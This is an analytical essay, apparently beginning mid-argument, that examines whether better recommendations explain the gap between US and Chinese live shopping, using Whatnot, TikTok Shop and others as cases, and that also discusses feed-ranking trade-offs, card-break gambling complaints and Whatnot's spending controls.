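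If the 58 million American buyers each spent as much as a Chinese user, US live sales would be about $73 billion, or between 5% and 6% of online retail. That would be a large increase, but still far short of the third of online retail that live shopping accounts for in China. Growing further would require many more buyers. Three out of four online buyers in the United States won't buy anything live this year, and a better home feed can't help Whatnot reach those who have never installed the app.

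PYMNTS's argument conflates two problems. One is how people already in the app find the right show, which Shaped's engineers might improve. The other is how people come to try live shopping at all, which depends much more on advertising, news and friends. Recent growth has come mostly from people who already buy. EMARKETER expects the number of US live buyers to rise by 9.5% in 2026, less than half the 2025 rate, while Parisi (2026) reports in *How brands are banking on live shopping this holiday season* that spending per buyer is growing by 23%.

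### Did China grow because its recommendations were better?

Chinese companies adopted real-time machine learning early, while Whatnot computed its predictions overnight for much of its growth. A better version of PYMNTS's argument is that, as a result, Chinese shoppers may have found good shows when American shoppers didn't.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. Gagne and Maini put Chinese live sales at $366 billion in 2021, or 11.7% of the country's online retail, and at an estimated $700 billion in 2023. Kuaishou's engineers described their 30-second training system in 2024, and the company began forecasting what hosts would sell next in July of that year. The most advanced methods arrived, or at least became public, after the market was already huge. Kuaishou's earlier systems were also faster than nightly updates, so better recommendations may have helped, but the gains in its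 published tests are far too small to explain hundreds of billions of dollars in sales.

Much of live shopping's growth in China also depended little on predicting what viewers would want to watch. Li Jiaqi, the "Lipstick King", has sold billions of dollars' worth of beauty products and has more than 100 million followers, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026). Followers who want to watch Li can open the app and go straight to his show.

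TikTok is a more direct comparison. ByteDance built the recommendation systems of both Douyin and TikTok, so the American app started with plenty of expertise in matching people with videos. EMARKETER notes that TikTok shows live sales to people who have never followed or engaged with the host. If discovery were the main obstacle, live selling should have done especially well on TikTok.

TikTok Shop, the app's shopping service, grew very quickly after its US launch in September 2023. The investment research firm Sacra, in *Whatnot at $359M/yr*, puts its US sales at about $9 billion in 2024, and NielsenIQ puts them at $15.82 billion in 2025. The latest figure, $23 billion, is in the title of EMARKETER's *TikTok Shop's $23 billion surge is forcing big name brands to rethink* (2026). But Americans spent most of this money on products they found elsewhere in the app, such as in recorded videos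 and on product pages, rather than in live shows. The live share of TikTok Shop's sales fell from 26% in July 2024 to 18% in July 2025. If those shares held for each whole year, live sales rose from about $2.3 billion to $2.8 billion, or by a little over 20%, while total sales rose by about 75%.

This evidence has become weaker in 2026. TikTok's live sales doubled in the first half of the year, according to Parisi. Better recommendations could be one reason, but TikTok had also added live auctions in 2025. *直播拍卖里藏着美国电商的下一个流量密码？* (2026), from the Chinese e-commerce news service 亿邦动力网, reports that auctions on TikTok Shop in the United States sell four times as much per hour as ordinary live shows. From January to April, their sales grew six times as fast as those of other live formats. Both kinds of show appear in the same app, so the difference suggests that the way a host sells matters a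 great deal. Other factors could explain part of it, since auction hosts may sell more expensive things and TikTok may have promoted its new format.

Meta gave up on live shopping despite having even more users. It closed Facebook's live-shopping feature in October 2022, saying that viewers were shifting toward short videos, and in March 2023 it stopped letting Instagram sellers tag products in live broadcasts. Meta has some of the world's best recommendation engineers, and Murrell used to be one of them. The closures show that a large audience and a good recommendation team weren't enough. They don't prove that Americans disliked live shopping, because Meta may have built a poor product or given up too soon.

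### Habits, apps, prices, hosts and trust

EMARKETER explains the gap between the countries without mentioning recommendations. Its analyst Carina Perkins says one reason is that people in China open social media intending to buy, while people in Britain and the United States still go there mainly to be social. In an April 2026 survey by EMARKETER and the reviews company Bazaarvoice, 29% of people who buy through social media said that live video had influenced a purchase, compared with 68% for short video.

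The survey is good evidence that live video now matters less to American shoppers than short clips do, but it can't show that they would always prefer short clips. Apps show people far more short videos than live sales, so short videos have more chances to influence them. A person who has never seen a good live show for her size and budget has little basis for a preference. The effects of habit and poor discovery are hard to separate here, and some of this evidence could fairly be used to support PYMNTS's argument.

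Surveys on live shopping also disagree widely. EMARKETER cites one by the software company Adobe in which 37% of consumers said they had bought something during or shortly after a live sale. It cites another, conducted with the marketing company impact.com, in which only 11% of people who shop through online creators had bought from a creator's live stream. EMARKETER's *Black Friday fuels surge in livestream shopping* cites a third, conducted for TikTok, in which three-quarters of people who engaged with TikTok Shop had bought from a live stream in the past year. The results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask, so a single percentage like the 68% is weak evidence.

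App design probably explains why live shopping was slow to grow in the United States better than it explains why it is still small. Alibaba added live video to Taobao, where people already came to shop and had accounts and saved payment details. Douyin and WeChat built shopping into their social features, whereas American social networks added it later. But Whatnot now combines video, bidding, payment and shipping labels in one app, and TikTok Shop also lets viewers pay without leaving. The remaining disadvantage is that fewer Americans are in the habit of shopping in a live-video app.

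Price is a more likely explanation. Chinese hosts offer steep discounts, and EMARKETER says that Americans see less value in the live sales available to them. It also warns that many brands can't afford to discount so heavily. NielsenIQ reports that even in China, brands are spending less on live selling because advertising has become so expensive, and that many now use live sales to launch a product before moving their money to cheaper channels. Some of China's live sales may therefore depend on promotions that lose money. Better recommendations wouldn't let an American shop match Chinese discounts, although they could reduce what it spends on finding buyers.

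Used goods and collectibles partly avoid the problem, because they have no standard price to discount. A buyer on Whatnot may hope to win a $60 jacket for $30 because few other bidders are watching. This may be one reason auctions have worked better in the United States than brands' live shows.

Delivery could also matter, but the evidence is weak. NielsenIQ reports that China handled 199 billion parcels in 2025 and notes that fast delivery is harder in the United States because people live farther apart. However, it is discussing groceries that arrive in under an hour, not live sales. Shipping charges may be a bigger obstacle than speed. In the earlier example, shipping and tax added $8.70 to a $50 jacket. A similar charge would more than double the price of a $5 shirt, however good the recommendation was.

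A live sale also needs a host who can talk entertainingly for hours. Parisi describes Oudware, a perfume seller with 215,000 followers that planned to broadcast on TikTok from 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. every day from Black Friday to mid-December, or 35 hours a week. Oudware makes more than $200,000 a month from live shopping, or more than $2.4 million a year, out of total revenue of more than $20 million. The effort is probably worthwhile for a company that does it well, but a small shop would struggle to spare a good host for that long.

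The supply of hosts depends partly on discovery, because people won't keep hosting if nobody watches. A system that found 50 interested viewers for a new seller might keep that seller going long enough to become a good host. But it couldn't make a dull host interesting, and if there were too few good hosts, it would mostly move viewers from one host to another.

The effect of distrust is harder to judge. NielsenIQ says that Western consumers have little trust in social media when they decide what to buy, but it does not show how much this reduces live sales. It gives more detail for India, where shoppers worry about fakes, returns and unreliable platforms. Those worries would make sense on Whatnot, where bids are binding and sellers can refuse to cancel. Whatnot ranks sellers partly by how reliably they ship, which helps buyers avoid the worst ones. A better feed could therefore reduce some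 distrust, but it would not reassure people who distrust 30-second auctions themselves.

### Whatnot's growth before the purchase

Whatnot's live sales rose from over $3 billion in 2024 to over $8 billion in 2025, before it bought Shaped. EMARKETER reports that shoppers spent more than $75 million on Whatnot on Black Friday 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and that four times as many people made their first purchase.

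Poor discovery may not have been a great barrier. Whatnot's sales multiplied by about 2.7 in a year, even though most listings had descriptions like "item as shown". People who used the app evidently found things to watch. EMARKETER's *Whatnot’s valuation soars as investors bet on livestream commerce* reports that users watched for an average of 80 minutes a day and that 80% of customers came back from one month to the next. But these figures describe the people who stayed. Someone who opened the app, saw ten shows about trading cards and deleted it would hardly affect the average.

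PYMNTS could reply that better discovery caused the growth. Whatnot did replace its nightly predictions with faster ones, probably around this time.

Tests at other companies give a rough idea of how much discovery could explain. In those that measured the value of goods sold, each new method raised it by less than 1%. Whatnot would have needed about 99 successive gains of 1% to increase its sales from $3 billion to $8 billion. Its own change may well have raised sales more than any one of those methods did, because it was starting from a slower system. But even a 20% gain, which would be extraordinary, would have brought sales to only $3.6 billion.

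The rest must have come from other things, such as new categories, new countries, more sellers and more people hearing about the app. These can reinforce each other, since more buyers attract more sellers and the added choice attracts more buyers. Better discovery could have strengthened that cycle in ways a short A/B test would miss. But several things were changing at once, and the yearly totals can't show how much each contributed.

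Whatnot is growing fast but is still small by the standards of American retail. Its $8 billion in sales in 2025 is at most about 0.7% of official US online retail sales, and the true share is lower because the $8 billion includes sales abroad. Gagne and Maini cite an estimate that 85% of Whatnot's users were American in March 2024. If 85% of its 2025 sales were also American, the US part would be $6.8 billion, or just under 0.6%. The American share has probably fallen since March 2024, as Whatnot credited European buyers and sellers with much of its growth that year.

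Whatnot's estimate of its market share is hard to reconcile with its sales. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Live shopping becoming core retail channel for everyday categories, Whatnot research* repeats the company's estimate that live shopping in North America and Europe is a $22 billion industry and that Whatnot has nearly 60% of it. But Whatnot's $8 billion in sales is 36% of $22 billion. The 60% may leave out some competitors or measure something other than sales. NielsenIQ gives Whatnot's 2025 sales as $6 billion, which may be an earlier figure for part of the year.

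### A smaller role than the forecasts promised

Live shopping looks like a failure in the United States partly because forecasts for it were so high. In 2021, the consulting firm McKinsey expected it to make up 10–20% of all online sales by 2026, and Coresight Research forecast a US market of $25 billion by 2023, according to Tubefilter (2021). Gagne and Maini cite a later forecast of $67.8 billion for 2026. EMARKETER's current figure for 2026 is less than a third of that.

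LaFontaine predicted in 2021 that US numbers would look like China's "today" within five to ten years, or by 2031 at the latest. If US live sales kept growing at 35% a year, they would reach about $89 billion by then, compared with China's $366 billion in 2021. US sales could still grow toward that level, as LaFontaine predicted, but they seem unlikely to reach it by 2031.

EMARKETER's *Whatnot's growth shows livestream shopping is finding its place* (2026), published the same day that PYMNTS blamed discovery, instead described live shopping as a separate kind of experience that is finding its own role and won't replace ordinary online shops. On this view, there may not be much of a gap to fix. A card collector may enjoy an evening of live shopping whether or not she wins anything, but someone who needs a phone charger wants to search, pay and leave, and wouldn't watch a host talk about chargers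 even if the app found the perfect show.

EMARKETER's view fits the evidence better, though live shopping could spread further than EMARKETER expects. Fashion already gets more orders than any other category on Whatnot, which started as a site for vinyl figures. Brands are also trying to give shoppers a reason to watch. Parisi reports that Tarte Cosmetics and Crocs planned products for the 2026 holidays that people could buy only in TikTok's live sales.

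According to Morton, Whatnot is adding structured listings to a live video marketplace, while its competitor eBay is adding live video to a marketplace that already has them. eBay's listings should make individual items easier to find, and the company already has millions of buyers with saved payment details. It has also begun paying affiliates, such as bloggers and deal sites, to send viewers to its live events, so it can find buyers outside its own feed.

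eBay Live's sales in Germany grew sevenfold in its first year, according to *eBay Live Germany GMV Grows 7x As New Study Shows Awareness Lead* (Morton, 2026). Without a starting figure, we can't tell whether the business is large or very small. Morton also reports an eBay-backed study in which more people had heard of eBay Live than of TikTok Shop, Amazon Live or Whatnot, though some may simply have recognized the name eBay. If eBay Live still sold much less than Whatnot despite greater awareness and better listings, neither low awareness nor poor listings could be the main thing holding live shopping back, and hosts and the atmosphere of a show would look more important.

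StockX, a marketplace for sneakers, clothes and collectibles, would be another useful case. It announced in June 2026 that it would launch live auctions that summer, with giveaways and a "sudden death" format much like Whatnot's, according to *StockX to debut live shopping* (Moore, 2026). StockX's sneakers are new, in their original boxes and of known models, so its software doesn't have to infer the product from a listing that says only "item as shown". One size 9 pair of a given model is much like another, and StockX already lets people bid on them at any time. If its customers ignored the live auctions, poor product data would be an unlikely reason.

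### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Poor discovery probably costs Whatnot some sales, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that live shopping is so much smaller in the United States than in China. The best evidence is that TikTok, which has excellent recommendations, sold Americans more and more goods up to 2025 while the share of those sales made through live shopping shrank. Habits and prices look like bigger causes. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other, so that judgment could change.

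Whatnot could use its own records to help find out whether poor discovery is holding back sales. Suppose 1,000 new users search for a denim jacket on an evening when suitable jackets are up for auction. If the app shows none of those jackets to 900 of the users, discovery is a serious problem. If it shows the jackets to nearly everyone and 980 still don't bid, the obstacle is something else, perhaps the price, the shipping charge or the wait for the right item. Whatnot could then ask some of the 980 why they didn't bid.

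An experiment would be more convincing. Whatnot could give its newest recommendations to new users in some randomly chosen regions, keep the older ones in the rest, and count how many new users in each group were still buying six months later. If discovery were the main barrier, the difference between the groups should be much larger than the 1% or so that other companies have found.

The other explanations need different tests. Offering free shipping to a random group of new buyers would show how much delivery charges matter, and offering a money-back guarantee could show how much trust matters. Whatnot could measure the effect of awareness by advertising in randomly chosen cities without changing the feed.

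Whatnot could also compare the countries where it operates. It presumably uses much the same recommendation system in all of them, so if British shoppers adopted live auctions at twice the rate of French shoppers, the software probably wouldn't be the cause. None of these tests would reproduce the conditions in China, but they could show how much of the gap between the United States and China a better feed can close.

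## How could better recommendations affect buyers and sellers on Whatnot?

Whatnot still has to decide what its recommendation system should aim for, however accurate the system becomes. Murrell told AlleyWatch that the standard recommendation playbook "just doesn't apply" to live selling. Murrell wants to balance what a buyer wants now against the long-term health of the marketplace, but those two aims can put different shows at the top of the feed.

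### Choosing what a good feed is worth

Suppose a buyer likes denim, and either of two shows could fill her first slot. The numbers here are invented. At an established seller's show, she has a 4% chance of buying something and would probably watch for six minutes. At a new seller's show, she has a 3% chance of buying something and would probably watch for four minutes. But the new seller has so few viewers that her visit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the seller will still be on Whatnot in six months. The established seller will stay whether she visits or not.

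The system could score each show in dollars:

score = (chance of a purchase × $4) + (minutes watched × value of a minute) + (rise in the chance that the seller stays × value of keeping a seller)

The $4 is Whatnot's 8% commission on a $50 jacket. People at the company would have to choose the other two values.

| Value of a minute | Value of keeping a seller | Established show | New show | First in the feed |
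|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $50 | $0.22 | $0.21 | Established |
| 1 cent | $100 | $0.22 | $0.26 | New |
| 4 cents | $100 | $0.40 | $0.38 | Established |

The predictions are the same in every row. Doubling the value of keeping a seller moves the new show to the top. Raising the value of a minute of watching puts the established show back in first place, because the buyer would watch it longer.

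Whatnot hasn't published the values it uses, and it's hard to estimate how much keeping a seller is worth. A new seller who sold $10,000 of clothes in a year would bring in $800 in commission, but some of the buyers would otherwise have bought from someone else on Whatnot. The effect of one extra viewer is even harder to estimate. Whatnot could measure it by giving randomly chosen new sellers more places in the feed and counting how many were still streaming six months later.

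### Giving a new show a chance

The example assumed that the system already knew how well the new show would sell. In practice it has to find out by exploration.

Suppose an established show has had 400 purchases in 10,000 views, a rate of 4%, while a new one has had two in 100, or 2%. A feed that ranks by average rate always picks the established show. The new show gets no more views, so its rate stays at 2% even if the low rate was just bad luck. A show that really sells at 4% would make two or fewer sales in its first 100 views almost a quarter of the time.

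A common solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty for a rate p after n views is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the established show and 1.4 for the new one. Adding two standard errors to each rate gives scores of about 4.4% and 4.8%, so the new show ranks first. If the new show keeps selling at 2%, its score drops below 4.4% after about 137 total views, and the established show returns to the top.

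Those 137 views would produce five or six purchases at the established show but only two or three at the new one, so the trial loses nearly three sales. If 10,000 weak shows a week each got a trial like this, the loss would be about 27,000 sales, or 0.2% of the 14 million orders a week implied by LaFontaine's "couple of million" a day. But a new show that turned out to convert 5% of views into sales would bring ten extra sales for every 1,000 views the feed moved to it.

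The bonus is only a rough estimate when a show has so few purchases. A more careful formula gives an upper limit of about 7% for the new show, not 4.8%. If the show had sold nothing in its first 100 views, the simple formula would give a standard error of zero, and the feed would permanently drop the show. But a show with a true sales rate of 2% has a 13% chance of selling nothing in 100 views. Engineers can avoid dropping such shows by starting each new show's estimate at the average for similar sellers.

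The trial also takes time, and a short show may be nearly over before the feed can use the result. Whatnot could benefit more from exploration by saving the result for the seller's next show.

### More viewers, but less control

Exploration could help a seller with good stock but few followers more than a small cut in fees would. The exploration job Whatnot advertised in December 2025, before the Shaped deal, involved leading several other engineers, so the company was already putting a team on the problem. Whatnot doesn't appear to have published how many sellers this work has helped.

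Other parts of Whatnot favor sellers who are already doing well. Value Added Resource, the e-commerce news site where Morton writes, reports that Whatnot's Premier Shops program offers sellers with the best service more visibility and lower fees. This rewards good service and helps buyers avoid bad sellers, but a slot that goes to a Premier Shop can't be used to test a newcomer.

Sellers may also have to pay for viewers. Sacra's *Whatnot Ads Increase Effective Take* estimates that advertising raises Whatnot's share of sales to about 12.5%, compared with a 6% commission at TikTok Shop. But in the earlier example of the $50 jacket, Whatnot's $4.00 commission and $2.00 payment fee, which also applies to shipping and tax, already came to 12% of the sale price without ads. If Sacra's figure includes both charges, ads add very little to the average seller's costs, though a seller who relies on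 them could pay much more.

Sellers who easily find viewers through Whatnot's unpaid feed don't need to buy ads, so Whatnot has a reason not to make that feed too good for them. But Whatnot also takes a commission on sales, so it earns more when buyers find things they want. The commission is probably the stronger incentive, given Whatnot's $8 billion in annual sales.

Morton warns that sellers could become more dependent on systems that determine which shows, products and accounts buyers see. If a seller's usual audience fell from 60 people to 40, the seller would have trouble telling whether the cause was a change in the ranking, a popular rival at the same hour, an advertiser in the first slot or a bad thumbnail.

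Whatnot's *Shop live with confidence* describes a tool called Account Health, which shows sellers their shipping speed, order fulfillment and compliance with the rules. This is useful because Whatnot also considers sellers' reliability when it ranks shows, but it wouldn't explain the missing 20 viewers. To explain them, the seller would need to know how many people had the show in their feeds and how many tapped on it. If the first number fell by a third, the problem was probably the ranking or the competition. If it held steady while taps fell, the seller should try a new thumbnail.

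Whatnot may provide more of this information in the future. Verrilli told Modern Retail that the company wants to use AI to help sellers understand their data and analyze their performance. Publishing the exact ranking formula would be riskier, because some sellers would exploit it. If they knew bids counted heavily, they could ask friends to bid just to move a show up the feed.

Sellers already get some help deciding what to stock. Morton describes a tool called Top Trends, which shows popular searches and categories, along with suggestions based on the seller's own activity. It would work less well if everyone followed the same advice. If 500 sellers all bought vintage Levi's, for example, they might not find enough bidders.

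### Easier finding and higher prices

A buyer would save time if the feed took her straight to a show with a jacket in her size. She might also pay more for the jacket, because the same feed would bring other people who wanted it.

In an ordinary auction, the price stops rising at about the most the second-highest bidder will pay. Suppose three people would pay up to $60, $50 and $20 for a jacket. If all three are watching, the first wins it for about $50. If the feed doesn't bring the second person to the show, the first wins it for about $20. The second person doesn't get the jacket in either case, but bringing them to the show moves about $30 from the buyer to the seller, minus Whatnot's commission.

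The result changes if another seller has a similar jacket. The feed could send the second person to that seller's show, so that both buyers got a jacket and neither pushed up the other's price. A feed designed to help buyers would spread them across shows, while one designed to raise prices would send them to the same show. Spreading buyers out would also help new sellers, because a bidder who makes little difference at a crowded show could keep a small auction going.

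### Time and money on the app

Some buyers find more on Whatnot than they can afford. In August 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes published a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal feature on Whatnot, under a headline that calls it the live-shopping app on which people are going broke. The headline doesn't show how common this is. A year earlier, Fortune had published *Inside the rise of Whatnot, the wildly-entertaining, FOMO-inducing, $5 billion shopping app* (Del Rey, 2025), whose title refers to the fear of missing out. A 30-second auction can create that fear whether the buyer found it through the feed, a search or a friend.

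Buyers spend 95 minutes a day on Whatnot, according to Verrilli, who credits the human connection with a live seller. The newsletter *Introducing the Live Shopping Update, in partnership with Whatnot* attributes the figure to the company's own State of Live Selling report. PYMNTS's *How Whatnot Turned Live Shopping Into a $6B Business* reported an earlier average of 80 minutes. Shaped's team could not have caused the increase, because Verrilli gave the higher figure too soon after the Shaped deal.

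An average of 95 minutes could mean that most people watch for about that long, or that out of every ten people, nine watch for half an hour and one watches for more than 11 hours. The second possibility would be much more worrying, and this average doesn't rule it out. The average also doesn't measure spending, since some people probably leave a show running while they do something else.

### Are card breaks gambling?

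The legal complaints against Whatnot are about sales that depend on chance, mainly card breaks. In some breaks, buyers choose a team and receive that team's cards, while in others they get a random spot. Whatnot's *Breaks feature for sellers* describes an "Auto-Randomize" setting that assigns buyers to spots when they win auctions. The complaints also cover "repacks", which are packs assembled from cards already removed from their original packaging.

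In spring 2026 the lawyer Paul Lesko filed arbitration demands against Whatnot on behalf of customers. There were nearly 70 by June, according to ESPN's *Could box breaking be considered gambling or a lottery?*. The customers argue that random breaks and repacks are illegal lotteries under California law and that Whatnot encourages compulsive spending. They want compensation and an end to the practices, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites the New York Times. An arbitrator would decide the claims, which are not a class action or technically a lawsuit, according to Value Added Resource's *Whatnot Faces Arbitration Claims as Legal Challenges Mount*.

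Lesko said that his clients had spent more than $252 million on Whatnot. If that total covers 70 people, the average is $3.6 million, so at least a few must have spent very large sums. They didn't necessarily lose all of it, because they received cards and may have sold some of them.

There are at least two related lawsuits. One, filed in July 2025 under the California False Claims Act, accuses Whatnot and its competitor Fanatics Live of running unlicensed lotteries and failing to pay the required taxes. Its 18 named plaintiffs had spent from a couple of hundred dollars to about $4 million on breaks. California's Department of Justice declined to take up the case, which doesn't settle whether the plaintiffs are right. ON360's *Digital Card ‘Repacks’ Draw Billions in Sales* (2026) reported in late August that the other, a Utah suit by the collector Kevin Parker, was on hold until an arbitrator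 decided whether it belonged in arbitration. No court or arbitrator appears to have ruled on whether Whatnot's breaks are gambling.

Lawyers disagree about how strong the argument is that breaks are gambling. Rick Trachok, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, told ESPN that gambling consists of a wager, chance and a prize, and that breaks could qualify. Jeff Ifrah, a specialist in gaming law, said it had historically been difficult to prove in court that collecting is gambling.

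Rob Veres, who owns a card shop that has never run breaks, gave ESPN an example that helps explain the complaints. A breaker sells 30 spots at $50 each, for a total of $1,500, from a box that costs $1,100 in Veres's shop. Together, the buyers pay 36% more than the shop price. If the cards inside are worth $1,100 and one of them is worth $600, the buyer who gets that card gains $550. The other 29 buyers share cards worth $500, or about $17 each, so they lose about $33 each on average. Veres estimates that 85% of people in breaks lose money, though this is a competitor's opinion rather than a measurement.

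Whatnot says it "absolutely" rejects the complaint's description of the company. In a statement published in Sports Illustrated's *Whatnot faces legal challenges over breaking practices*, it says that it prohibits gambling and strictly enforces that ban, and that breaks are a long-standing part of collecting. Whatnot also bans raffles and requires every customer in a break to receive at least one card. The card requirement may help its defense. Armen Vartian, a lawyer who specializes in collectibles, advises breakers to give every buyer something because the sale could otherwise count as a lottery.

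Whatnot adds that only 4% of its sellers run breaks. This figure doesn't show how much money breaks bring in, because a small group of busy sellers could account for a large share of sales. ON360 reports that sports cards were Whatnot's top US category in 2025, with more than 6.4 million packs sold a month, but gives no figure for how many were used in breaks.

### What the spending controls can stop

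Whatnot lets buyers check how much time and money they have spent, and set reminders and limits. Buyers can dismiss a reminder, but reaching a limit stops them from watching or buying for the rest of the week or month. Whatnot says its staff can't remove a limit once a buyer has reached it, which makes limits a safeguard for people who decide in advance what they can afford.

The controls are optional, though, and anyone with the account's PIN can raise or delete a limit before reaching it. A buyer who has spent $240 of a $250 limit could raise it to $500 during an auction.

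Buyers can also spend more than their spending limit. In Whatnot's example, someone with a limit of 1,000 who has spent 900 can still make a purchase of 150, which brings the total to 1,050. The app blocks only the next purchase. Pre-bids can exceed the limit by more, because the app counts the current winning bid instead of the buyer's maximum. For example, a buyer with a $250 limit might leave five pre-bids of up to $100 each, all currently winning at $10. The app would count $50 toward the limit. If all five bids rose to the maximum and won, the buyer would owe $500 and couldn't use the limit as a reason to cancel.

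Whatnot says it can't feasibly check every bid against every user's limit during a live auction. It could still count the full value of pre-bids, which buyers place before the auction begins, toward the limit. This would sometimes block people who would have lost most of their auctions, but the limit would work much more as its name suggests.

Whatnot's weekly limit ends at an awkward time for Americans. The week ends at midnight on Saturday in Greenwich Mean Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter and 8 p.m. in summer. A New Yorker who reaches the limit on Saturday afternoon can start buying again that evening, and Whatnot sends a notification when the limit ends. Limits don't renew, so the buyer has none in the new week until they set another.

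About one in three Whatnot employees work in trust and safety, and the company's buyer protection covers items that don't arrive, arrive damaged or don't match the seller's description. These measures help protect buyers from dishonest or careless sellers, but not from spending more than they can afford.

### Do recommendations cause overspending?

There appears to be no public evidence that Whatnot's recommendations caused the overspending in these complaints, or that the Shaped deal made it worse. The False Claims suit predates the deal by a year, and Lesko filed the arbitration demands a few months before the deal. The claims ESPN describes are about how breaks work and how Whatnot supervises them, not the order of shows in the feed.

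Whatnot also uses methods other than ranking to encourage people to keep using the app. *Whatnot Launches Gems Buyer Reward Program, Introduces Cancellation Fees For Sellers*, by Morton, describes points that buyers earn by completing challenges and can exchange for rewards such as animations and coupons. Anyone measuring the feed's effect would have to separate it from the effects of programs like this.

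Better recommendations could still lead some people to spend more than they can afford. Whatnot's ranking relies heavily on predicted views, bids and orders, and someone who joins ten breaks a night produces plenty of all three. Unless Whatnot has added safeguards, the feed will probably offer that person more breaks the next night. Views, bids and orders don't show whether the person can afford them. Whatnot's reported 170% rise in cross-category buying doesn't resolve this concern, because it doesn't show what caused the increase or whether people bought jackets instead of cards or in addition to them.

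An ordinary A/B test could miss the harm. Two new feeds could each add $50,000 to sales, one because 1,000 people each buy an extra $50 jacket and the other because ten people each spend an extra $5,000 on breaks. Average sales would be the same, so Whatnot would also need to compare how spending is distributed, how many people reach their limits and how many ask to cancel orders. It could also ask buyers a month later whether they were glad they had made their purchases.

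Whatnot could also stop recommending breaks to people who have reached a spending reminder. Its guide to the controls doesn't mention any change to the feed. Whatnot could go further by restricting the breaks themselves. Fanatics Live bans spins, rolls and third-party randomized results, although it faces the same False Claims suit. If an arbitrator's decision led Whatnot to drop random breaks, its feed could no longer recommend them.
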